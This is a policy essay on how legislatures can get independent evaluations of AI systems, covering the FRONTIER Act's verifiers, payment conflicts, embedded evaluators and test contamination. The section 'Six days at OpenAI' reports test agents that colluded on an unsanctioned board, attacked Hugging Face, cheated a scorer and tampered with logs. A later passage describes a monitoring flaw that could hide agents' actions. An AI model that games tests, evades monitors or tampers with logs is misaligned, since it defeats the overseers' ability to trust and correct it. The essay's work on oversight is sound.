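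Verifiers would have a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and a developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The verifier would have to describe any limits on its access in its report. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before the government saw it. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to file a supplement. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to check an earlier result.

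Some in the industry object to the auditing rules in the draft bill that the FRONTIER Act came from. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic who called them an "aggressive auditing regime". By September the act was still waiting for a committee hearing. Obernolte hoped to get one in November, according to Saxena. Like H.R. 10946, it will lapse if it does not pass by January 2027.

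#### Paying the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could hire another agency if they disliked the rating, so agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed.

Suppose an honest but harsh report gives a verifier a 50% chance of losing a client whose future fees are worth $20 million. The expected cost is $10 million. If the verifier writes a lenient report instead, there is a 5% chance that someone exposes the mistake, in which case it loses its licence and $100 million in future business. That expected cost is only $5 million, so the verifier does better by being lenient. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 10% for the honest report to be the better financial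 choice.

The bill has some safeguards against this. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had properly warned the developer. Extra assessments would raise the chance of exposure. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Few firms might take the work without that protection, but it would remove one reason to be careful.

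Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers no longer choose their verifiers. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an administrator independent of companies and verifiers would assign a verifier to each job and pay it. In the example above, the verifier would no longer lose fees for a harsh report, so honesty would be the better choice even at a 5% chance of exposure. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto. Industry already funds some oversight this way in the United States, where public companies pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors and drug companies pay for the FDA's reviews.

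I think this is the best available answer to the payment problem, though some of its proponents work for organisations that evaluate AI and might benefit from it. It also makes it very important who appoints the administrator. If the Commerce Secretary did, the executive would be choosing who examined models that its own departments used.

#### Catastrophes and benefit claims

The bigger difficulty for the benefits committee is that the verifiers would look for catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving something like a weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Software that wrongly refused 10,000 disability claims would not qualify, so a verifier could do exactly what the bill intends without reading any medical letters.

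Kalkar and colleagues think that this focus neglects more common harms. They propose that verifiers assess a particular service in a particular setting, and reassess it when the underlying model changes. Connecticut's pilot comes closest to this, because it covers AI systems and not just the models they are built on.

Verifiers of that kind would need information from the model developer as well as from the agency. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan, where the state unemployment agency depended on an outside company for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible and complete figures on time, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require model developers to share technical information with anyone licensed to verify a service built on their models.

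The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audits on frontier developers, which would displace much of Illinois's law. But according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states would keep their own rules on what they buy and how they use it. A state legislature could still, for example, bar its benefits department from signing contracts that don't allow independent tests.

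### Six days at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company can see things that customers, and regulators reading reports, would not. The best example so far followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

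Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and seemed to want to understand how its scorer worked. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), it took them less than four hours to develop a way to cheat on any task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

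GAO's investigators could not have found this, because they tested chatbots as ordinary customers and it happened during OpenAI's internal testing. A legislature would want to know about it when deciding whether agencies should let such agents run unsupervised.

However, OpenAI set important limits. It defined the period of the incident as 7 to 13 July, although the online version by Wijk and colleagues gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but readers have to trust three people who saw the original. On the day of publication, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything about the incident.

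Six days was also too short to fully explain why the agents behaved as they did. METR later called for investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

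A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and suggested a law giving investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The comparison is useful because Congress created the board by statute, and it can investigate without an airline's invitation, demand evidence and publish its own conclusions.

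### What followed the September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month committing them to outside auditors.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting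 its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic would pay for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

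Anthropic's October agreement with METR looks considerably better. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may then describe what it removed and whether it agreed with the request. But SecureBio, a non-profit that carries out narrower biosafety reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

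In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right that they will miss things, but six people can investigate one serious incident well, as three did at OpenAI.

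OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

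Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer's monitoring review, whose evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. But an embedded evaluator still needs the company's consent to stay. Influence that depends on the goodwill of the company being examined would fail Philip Pettit's test for democratic control, even if the company has been generous so far.

Supporters can reply that ejecting a respected evaluator would hurt a company's reputation, since everyone would assume it had something to hide. I think that would deter a company from expelling METR the week after a bad report, but it would do less to stop the company from quietly declining to renew an agreement or offering the next evaluator a narrower question.

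### Whether a committee could order a test

Legislators who intend to rely on outside evaluators need a way to request evaluations. In Britain, a parliamentary committee can question the AI Security Institute and read what it publishes, but the committee has no right to commission a test, and ministers largely decide which unpublished results civil servants share with it. An American committee can also question CAISI's officials but cannot direct their work. Embedded evaluators have no obligations to either legislature beyond those they have to the public.

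The FRONTIER Act would give Congress information, but few test results. Committees would receive a yearly GAO report on the market for verifiers, including how independent they are of the industry. From 2028, Congress would also get a yearly report on safety incidents, with company names removed and figures combined. The full assessments would go to the Commerce Department, and the Attorney General could request them. Everyone else would see redacted versions.

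Congress might not learn promptly about the most serious risks. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. Congress would receive a copy of each suspension order, but if the Secretary did nothing, there would be no order to send. A twice-yearly report on the Secretary's use of this power might mention the case, but members could wait months for it.

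A determined committee would have other ways to see the assessments. The bill exempts them from Freedom of Information Act requests, but that act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. GAO could probably obtain any copies the department held, since they would be agency records. The bill also lets the department request the supporting material, though GAO might find it hard to get anything the department had never requested.

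Committees can also issue subpoenas. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders promising extensive investigations of AI companies. Subpoenas can obtain existing test results, but they can't show how a model reads medical letters if nobody has tested it.

Kalkar and colleagues' own proposal has a similar gap. Full reports would go to the company and the body that oversees verifiers, and to regulators or courts where a problem needed correcting. Policymakers would receive only combined findings without names. This would protect trade secrets and help a legislature write better rules, but it would not help members decide whether to end a particular contract.

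A few amendments to the FRONTIER Act would give congressional committees much of what they need from outside evaluators. Verifiers could send unredacted reports to the relevant committees, under the same security rules that apply to the department. A committee chair or senior minority member could have the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment, paid for from a pooled fund. Companies would worry about leaks and about members ordering tests to harass them. Secure reading rooms and a limit on the number of requests would address much of that concern.

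Even then, Congress would have a right only to tests for catastrophic risk. To find out whether an update had changed how the benefits software read medical letters, the legislature would need the department's contract to give it a right to test that software.

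## What makes an evaluator independent of the provider

An evaluation team might pass an ordinary check for financial conflicts even if the company whose software it is testing could influence almost every step of its work. Suppose the department's contract gives the legislature a right to test the benefits software, and the committee hires a university to do it. The legislature pays, and nobody on the team owns shares in the company. But the company chooses the old claims for the test, runs the software on its own servers and reads the draft report before the committee does. One of the researchers will start a job at the company in the autumn.

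An evaluator's independence from a provider depends on at least seven things: who chooses the question, who pays, who controls access, who sees the test beforehand, who employs the staff before and after the work, whose tools the evaluator uses for the analysis, and who may publish. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

### Questions, money, staff and publication

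A provider can strongly influence an evaluation just by choosing its question. When outside researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided which days counted as the incident. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of an association of leading developers, treats outside assessment as a complement to the developers' own work, for use "where appropriate". A developer that decides when it is appropriate can limit evaluators to questions whose honest answers would not damage it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need before testing starts, and justify any later change. This would also make it harder for evaluators to quietly drop a test because it gave an awkward result.

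As with licensed verifiers, the main problem with payment is that an auditor may want future work from the same client. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that some professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. Few companies build frontier models, and an auditor whose only clients were five of them, all paying the same, would get 20 percent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in the rules.

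Industry money is less of a problem when the funders cannot choose the researchers or edit the results. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. One committee oversees its research and another reviews it, independently of the sponsors and of each other. Some people propose pooled funds for licensed verifiers based on a similar idea. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start such a fund, but that might give the companies' own association a say in the early rules.

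Many people who could evaluate frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in a company they audit, and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They also favour cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. If those periods would exclude too many specialists, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

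These rules don't cover friendships or shared assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff, who often know each other and think about AI risk in similar ways. Such a team could test the benefits software competently and never ask whether claimants with mental illness understand the form. Adding a welfare adviser to the team would probably help more than another conflict-of-interest declaration.

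Evaluators also need to be able to publish, within limits. METR can do so under its agreement with Anthropic, but SecureBio cannot. Some secrecy is sensible, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a tension between being open about methods and avoiding helping others reproduce dangerous capabilities. A company can reasonably correct factual errors and ask evaluators to remove a trade secret, but it has too much control if it can also stop them from mentioning that they removed something.

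### Rehearsing with the test materials

Failing one condition can ruin an evaluation that meets most of the others. In 2005 the US Department of Homeland Security began developing a new monitor to find nuclear material in trucks and shipping containers. The existing monitors could detect radiation but could not identify its source, so a load of granite or kitty litter might set them off. An officer then had to inspect the load with a handheld detector. The new monitors, called advanced spectroscopic portals, were meant to distinguish harmless sources from dangerous ones. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) puts the expected cost of the original plan at $2 billion to $3 billion.

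GAO found in October 2006 that the department had based its case for the monitors on assumptions about how well they would work, not on test results. That month Congress barred the department from buying them on a large scale until the Secretary certified that they would bring "a significant increase in operational effectiveness". To support the certification, the department's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office tested three manufacturers' monitors in Nevada in February and March 2007.

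In *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, Aloise and Rhodes (2007) testified for GAO to a House subcommittee that the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office's tests of new radiation monitors were biased. Before the official test, the office held "dry runs" and "dress rehearsals" in which the manufacturers collected readings and adjusted their software. Almost all the materials in the official test, and most combinations of them, were identical to those in the rehearsals. The manufacturers also had staff on site during the official test to repair the monitors and watch the data as it came in.

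The test was easy in other ways too. A smuggler might hide uranium among harmless goods that give off radiation. Officials from the national laboratories warned in November 2006 that the masking materials in the test plan were too weak. The detection office rejected their suggestion to use stronger ones, saying it could not get them before the June 2007 certification deadline.

The office also tested the existing handheld detectors without border officers' normal step of sending unclear readings to specialists. This could have made the old system look worse than it was. A test of the benefits software could make the same mistake if it compared the software with caseworkers who were not allowed to call a claimant's doctor.

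After scoring the official results, the office told GAO that it had also run some blind tests, in which neither its testers nor the manufacturers knew what materials to expect. But staff had used some of the same nuclear materials every day to calibrate the monitors. The office had also not consulted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement experts, about how many runs it needed for a reliable result.

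The manufacturers did not pay for these tests, choose the question or control what the government published. But the office that ran the tests was also in charge of developing and buying the monitors, and it was working to a deadline. Aloise and Rhodes recommended that any further testing go to a group within the department that had no part in the purchase. A benefits department that tested its own software just before asking for a renewal would be in much the same position as the detection office, even if the software company was not involved in the testing.

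GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) found the next round of tests, in 2008, more credible, partly because the detection office had kept the manufacturers out of running them. The new monitors were better than the old ones at finding certain nuclear materials behind light shielding, but the difference was less noticeable when the shielding was slightly thinner or thicker. GAO also noted that the office had not finished improving the old monitors' software, so nobody knew how well they could perform. GAO estimated the lifetime cost of a standard new monitor at about $822,000, compared with $308,000 for an old one.

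Border officers then tried the new monitors at real crossings and seaports. To pass, the monitors had to send at least 80 percent fewer harmless loads for further inspection than the old ones did. In early 2009 they sent more than the old ones, and officials suspended the trial after about two weeks. Engineers raised the alarm thresholds, and in the second trial that summer the monitors sent about 70 percent fewer. During the field tests the monitors sometimes would not turn on or run long enough to finish a day's testing.

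The Secretary never certified the monitors. In July 2011 the detection office's director told Congress that the programme would end in its original form. According to Government Executive (2011), the department planned to use the 13 monitors it had already bought to gather data for a future competition. The Secretary notified Congress of the cancellation in October.

The Center for Public Integrity's *Officials turn to cheaper detectors to find a terrorist's nuclear materials* describes a later hearing at which an official credited congressional oversight and GAO's recommendations with improving how the office ran its programmes. Officials have good reason to praise oversight in front of the members who conduct it, but the 2008 tests did fix one of the main faults that GAO had identified in 2007.

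GAO's staff ran no tests of their own, but they read the test plans, watched some of the tests and consulted experts at four national laboratories who knew the physics and did not sell the monitors. Border officials, who would have to use the monitors, also told GAO their concerns. A legislature may find it harder to assemble a similar group for a frontier model, because so many of the experts work for developers.

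### Tests that the software has already seen

An AI company can prepare a model for a test without meaning to. Developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text, which may include published test questions and their answers. A company might also adjust a model repeatedly until it does well on a familiar test, as the monitor manufacturers did with their software. Either way, the score overstates how well the model will handle new cases.

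Suppose the benefits department gave the company many of its old claims to train the software. An evaluator later draws 1,000 claims from the same archive, and 600 of them were in the training data. The software decides 99 percent of those 600 correctly but only 85 percent of the other 400. Its overall score is 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 85, or 93.4 percent. The evaluator would report an error rate of 6.6 percent, when the rate for new claimants was 15 percent.

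Comparing the two groups of claims would expose the problem, but perhaps only the company knows which claims it used. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* also reports the federal guidance to keep test data from suppliers, which would prevent this. The benefits department receives new claims every day, so an evaluator could take claims made after the company finished the current version and ask experienced caseworkers to decide them separately. The software cannot have seen those claims in training.

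Keeping the test secret is harder when the software runs on the company's servers, because the company could keep a copy of every claim the evaluator sends. A second test with the same claims might then show only that the company had fixed those particular mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure computing environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the test. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the test material, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial use. Until such systems are ready for routine use, an evaluator can use each batch of claims only once. The contract should also forbid the company from keeping or learning from the test data, although compliance would be hard to check.

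### What each kind of access can show

Stephen Casper and colleagues set out the main argument about access in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an evaluator can send a model inputs and read its outputs, but cannot see how it produces them. Nobody can try every input, so a model may pass thousands of tests and still fail badly on a rare input. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings and retrain it, which makes hidden failures easier to find. The paper also argues that auditors should see information such as the model's documentation, its training data and the developer's own test results.

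In practice, different kinds of access support different claims:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | A claim it could support | A claim it could not support alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Try the product as a customer | The safeguards failed in these cases | Such failures are rare |
| Use without filters | Question a version that has no safeguards | The model can do something dangerous | Ordinary users can get it to do so |
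| Internal records | Read test results and incident reports, and interview staff | The company knew about a fault by a certain date | The company recorded every fault |
| The model itself | Examine and alter its internal workings | A rare input triggers a hidden failure | The finished service treats claimants correctly |
| Logs of real use | Check a sample of actual decisions | The software wrongly refuses a certain share of claims | A particular part of the model causes the errors |

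*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes an intermediate level, "grey-box" access, which falls short of the whole model but may include the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. If the benefits software refused a claim, a black-box tester would see only the refusal, while a grey-box tester might see that the model gave "refuse" a probability of 51 percent and "grant" 49 percent. The grey-box tester could then identify borderline decisions without submitting the same claim hundreds of times.

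Brundage and colleagues go further and grade whole audits by how much the auditors take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but they would need ways to detect what it had left out, such as tracking its computing power to see whether it had trained a model it never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Members who hear that a firm has audited a system should therefore ask how much of the evidence came from the provider.

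Estimating the error rate from a sample of refusals takes only the department's files, so access to the model's internals is less useful for the benefits vote than one might expect. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly argues that a developer's own teams have the deepest technical access, but users and outside researchers often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss. The committee should decide which claim it needs to check, then ask for the access that check requires.

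A provider may refuse to give evaluators access. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company does this without adequate justification, as financial auditors can. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a finding, so that a company could not pass by keeping them out. Both ideas fit well where a company's permission lapses unless the legislature renews it, because the company would then have a reason to cooperate.

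### Legal protection for outsiders

Researchers who have no agreement with a provider avoid the restrictions one could impose, but they risk being sued. Many AI companies forbid users to try to get past their safeguards, which safety researchers may need to do. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for good-faith research: companies would promise not to sue the researchers, and they would not close their accounts. The second protection would matter in practice, since the companies' systems suspended some of the accounts used in GAO's covert tests.

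Brundage and colleagues support such protections for researchers who follow established good practice. Without conditions, someone planning a cyberattack could claim to be doing research. A sensible rule might require researchers to protect personal data and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them.

A legislature that wants outsiders to test public services would also have to check whether its own laws allow it. A university that submitted invented disability claims to the benefits department could commit an offence, even if it took no money. The legislature could authorise named researchers to submit such claims and require the department to cancel any payments. This would protect the researchers but would not entitle them to the company's records. Without those records, they could probably find examples of wrongful decisions more easily than they could estimate an error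 rate.

### Using the provider's tools

Legislatures have begun to use AI from the companies they might need to evaluate. The US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 over data security concerns, then announced in September 2025 that it would offer a version to thousands of staff. The European Parliament's archivists have used Anthropic's Claude to answer questions about historical documents. GAO has experimented with running language models in a computing environment it controls.

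Most of this use is probably harmless. Asking a chatbot to shorten a speech, for example, doesn't compromise a member's independence. But an auditor's independence is at risk when the auditor uses a company's model to plan or carry out an evaluation of that company. If the company can read the auditor's conversations, it may learn which weaknesses the auditor suspects and what the test will contain. It could then prepare for the test as the monitor manufacturers did, even without being invited to a rehearsal.

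The model might also be a poor judge of its maker's work. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models tended to score their own writing above other text that people considered equally good. An audit office might want to use a model to check hundreds of the benefits software's refusals, since caseworkers would take months. If the same model underlies the benefits software, it may favor its own reasoning and approve the mistakes.

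Dependence on a supplier can also become expensive. ExecutiveGov reports that GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal use of AI to slow as introductory discounts expire. He was talking about executive agencies, but an audit office could face the same problem if it had redesigned its work around one company's assistant. Leaving the supplier would then be expensive, and the office might hesitate to offend it.

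The contract terms for USAi, the General Services Administration's AI service for federal agencies, limit suppliers' access to records of conversations, according to Biometric Update. Audit offices could insist on similar terms, though they would still have to trust the supplier to follow them.

Using several suppliers offers a different kind of protection. Suppose two companies' models each miss 10 percent of wrongful refusals. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 1 percent would escape both. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so the mistakes probably overlap. If the models shared half their misses, 5 percent would escape both. An auditor should therefore still have people check a random sample, including cases on which the models agree.

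Running a model in-house gives a confidential audit the strongest protection. Thomas recommends considering open-weight models, which can be downloaded and run on an organisation's own computers, to save money. They would also keep the auditor's questions away from the supplier and prevent it from changing or withdrawing the model during an audit. However, foreign developers make many of these models, which restricts their use in the US government, and the audit office would need staff to maintain them. The developer would also still have influenced how the model was trained, so an office should not use a company's open-weight model as the only judge of that company's products.

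For the benefits audit, a slightly weaker model that the office controls would often be a better choice than the best model from the company being examined. Sorting documents and finding relevant passages do not require the most capable system, and people can check the results.

### Pay, lobbying and fellowships

Transformer reports that Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so it could compete with AI companies for specialists. Better pay may also protect independence, because evaluators who can afford to stay have less reason to please a future employer.

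Strict rules about which jobs evaluators can take after they leave can make recruitment harder. Suppose a specialist earns $200,000 at an audit office and could earn $600,000 at an AI company. A rule that kept them out of the industry for a year after leaving could cost them up to $600,000 in pay, and many candidates would decline the audit job. A rule that covered only the companies they had evaluated would cost them much less and still address the most obvious conflict of interest.

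Companies can also influence evaluation before it starts, by lobbying. Lobbyists have a better chance of persuading members to remove an access right from a bill or leave an evaluator's budget flat than of altering an auditor's figures. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying across all subjects in a year, slightly more than the old Office of Technology Assessment's final budget in today's dollars. Zach Graves, who has proposed rebuilding the office, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

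Fellowships bring the AI industry closer to the people who oversee it. The Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. The Foundation for American Innovation trains existing staff and helps run a programme for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics say such schemes too often have links to the industry. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association.

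Kevin Kosar considers even industry-funded fellowships broadly positive, especially when they persuade technically skilled people to stay in government. His view is reasonable because an office without a fellow may end up relying on a company's briefing, whereas a fellow at least works for the member every day. Industry funding is also not evidence that any fellow has changed a bill or a finding to suit a sponsor. But a fellow could favour a sponsor without noticing, and nobody else in the office might know enough to object.

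Kosar also asks why Congress relies on the private sector for this expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Until Congress hires its own experts, the benefits committee could let a privately funded fellow explain how language models work or help prepare a hearing. It should not let a fellow whose sponsor supplied the software, or hopes to replace it, choose the claims used to test it.

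## Whether evaluators can judge systems more capable than themselves

An evaluator can be fully independent of the provider and still be unable to tell a good decision from a bad one. Suppose the provider argues for using its benefits software because it reads medical evidence better than caseworkers do. If it does, caseworkers who disagree with the software will usually be wrong, so it seems odd to ask them to check it. But the main argument for delegating decisions to the software no longer holds if the provider's claim is false.

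If a legislature accepted an AI system because it takes days instead of months, people can check its work, since they could have done the same work more slowly. There is more reason to doubt that evaluators can judge a system that was given a job because nobody else can do it as well.

### The comparability argument

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government rest on an unstated assumption that the people who oversee a power have roughly the same kind of mind as whoever holds it. Legislators can't set interest rates as well as a central bank, but with the help of staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and eventually choose a new one. Rost calls this kind of gap in ability "bounded", and calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the work independently.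 Explanations, hearings and penalties would then fail together, because each depends on independent evaluation.

Rost's main example of a radical gap is a hypothetical superintelligent authority, which is very different from benefits software. Rost applies the argument to existing arrangements, such as sentencing tools and medical devices, in a paper with "self-referential opacity" in its title. The phrase refers to a company that writes its own safety rules, runs the tests and interprets the results, rather than to a system too clever for anyone to follow. Appointing an outside evaluator would address that problem even if the evaluator were no cleverer than the company's staff.

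The comparability claim is too strong if it means that overseers must be as capable as what they oversee. Rost points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as good at physics as the people who built them, and that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works. Rost also suggests that capability may matter less than whether a system adapts to being overseen. Ordinary disclosure might be enough to govern a very powerful protein-folding model but not a weaker system that responds strategically to its overseers.

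Judging a decision is also often easier than making it, especially for someone with more time and evidence. Suppose caseworkers decide 90 percent of disability claims correctly, the software decides 95 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Among 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| | Caseworkers right | Caseworkers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 855 | 95 |
| Software wrong | 45 | 5 |

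An evaluator who treated the caseworkers' answers as correct would count all 140 disagreements as software errors and report an error rate of 14 percent. The true rate is 5 percent, so a legislature that relied on the test could withdraw a good system.

The evaluator could instead send the 140 disputed files to a panel of doctors and senior caseworkers, who would spend a day on each and order new medical examinations. If the panel decided every file correctly, it would find 45 software errors and miss only the five cases in which the software and the caseworker were both wrong. The evaluator would report a software error rate of 4.5 percent, even though no caseworker is as accurate as the software. The method works less well if the software and the caseworkers make the same mistakes more often, as they might if the company trained the software on the caseworkers' old decisions. The panel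 should therefore also examine some files on which the software and the caseworkers agree.

### How a layperson can judge an expert

People had to decide which experts to trust long before AI. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and considers five kinds of evidence: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

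#### Arguments

Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only an expert can judge, from exoteric ones, which a layperson can check. Most of an expert's argument is esoteric. A layperson can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and take this as some evidence of who knows more. Speed and fluency are much weaker signs, since a skilled debater can have both without being right.

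Language models can quickly produce fluent arguments for almost any position, so fluency is even weaker evidence of sound judgement here. A model's explanation for refusing a claim may also differ from what actually caused the refusal. Statements that non-experts can check are more useful. If the explanation cites a doctor's letter of 3 March saying that the claimant can walk 200 metres, any member of staff can check the file for it. A legislature could require every refusal to cite evidence this way. That would expose invented evidence, but not misjudgements about what real evidence means.

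#### Agreement

A second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of even a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

Suppose an evaluator has a set of disputed refusals, half of them correct, and uses a language model to review them. The model upholds 90 percent of the correct refusals and 30 percent of the wrong ones. When it upholds a refusal, the odds that the refusal is correct are 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. If a second model with the same accuracy makes unrelated mistakes and also upholds the refusal, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But suppose the two models were trained on much of the same text, and the second upholds 95 percent of the correct refusals that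 the first upheld and 80 percent of the wrong ones. The odds are then 3 × 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 3.6 to 1, and the probability is 78 percent, only three percentage points higher than with one model.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that agreement between dependent experts can sometimes add evidence. He may be right, since an expert who follows another might have chosen carefully whom to follow. But agreement between similar models still deserves much less weight than their number suggests. Their disagreements are more useful, because an evaluator can use them to decide which files to give to a person.

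#### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that someone has mastered their field. The equivalent for a model is a high score on a professional exam or a standard test. A person who passes a medical exam usually has many related abilities that the exam did not cover, but it is risky to assume the same of a model, because its abilities can be very uneven. In a January discussion of the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ability to make coffee in the real world at the level of tasks that take a person about two minutes, far below what the model could do in software.

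Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a review of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A model has no financial interests of its own, but the company that trained it does, and training can also introduce a bias that nobody intended. If the department had rewarded caseworkers for refusing claims, software trained on their decisions might also be too inclined to refuse them. An evaluator should therefore ask what the company trained the software to do, as well as who paid for it.

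#### Track record

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. Hardly anyone could have worked out in 2001 whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else understands the method. Similarly, if software predicted which claimants would return to work, members could judge it by waiting a year and counting how many predictions were right.

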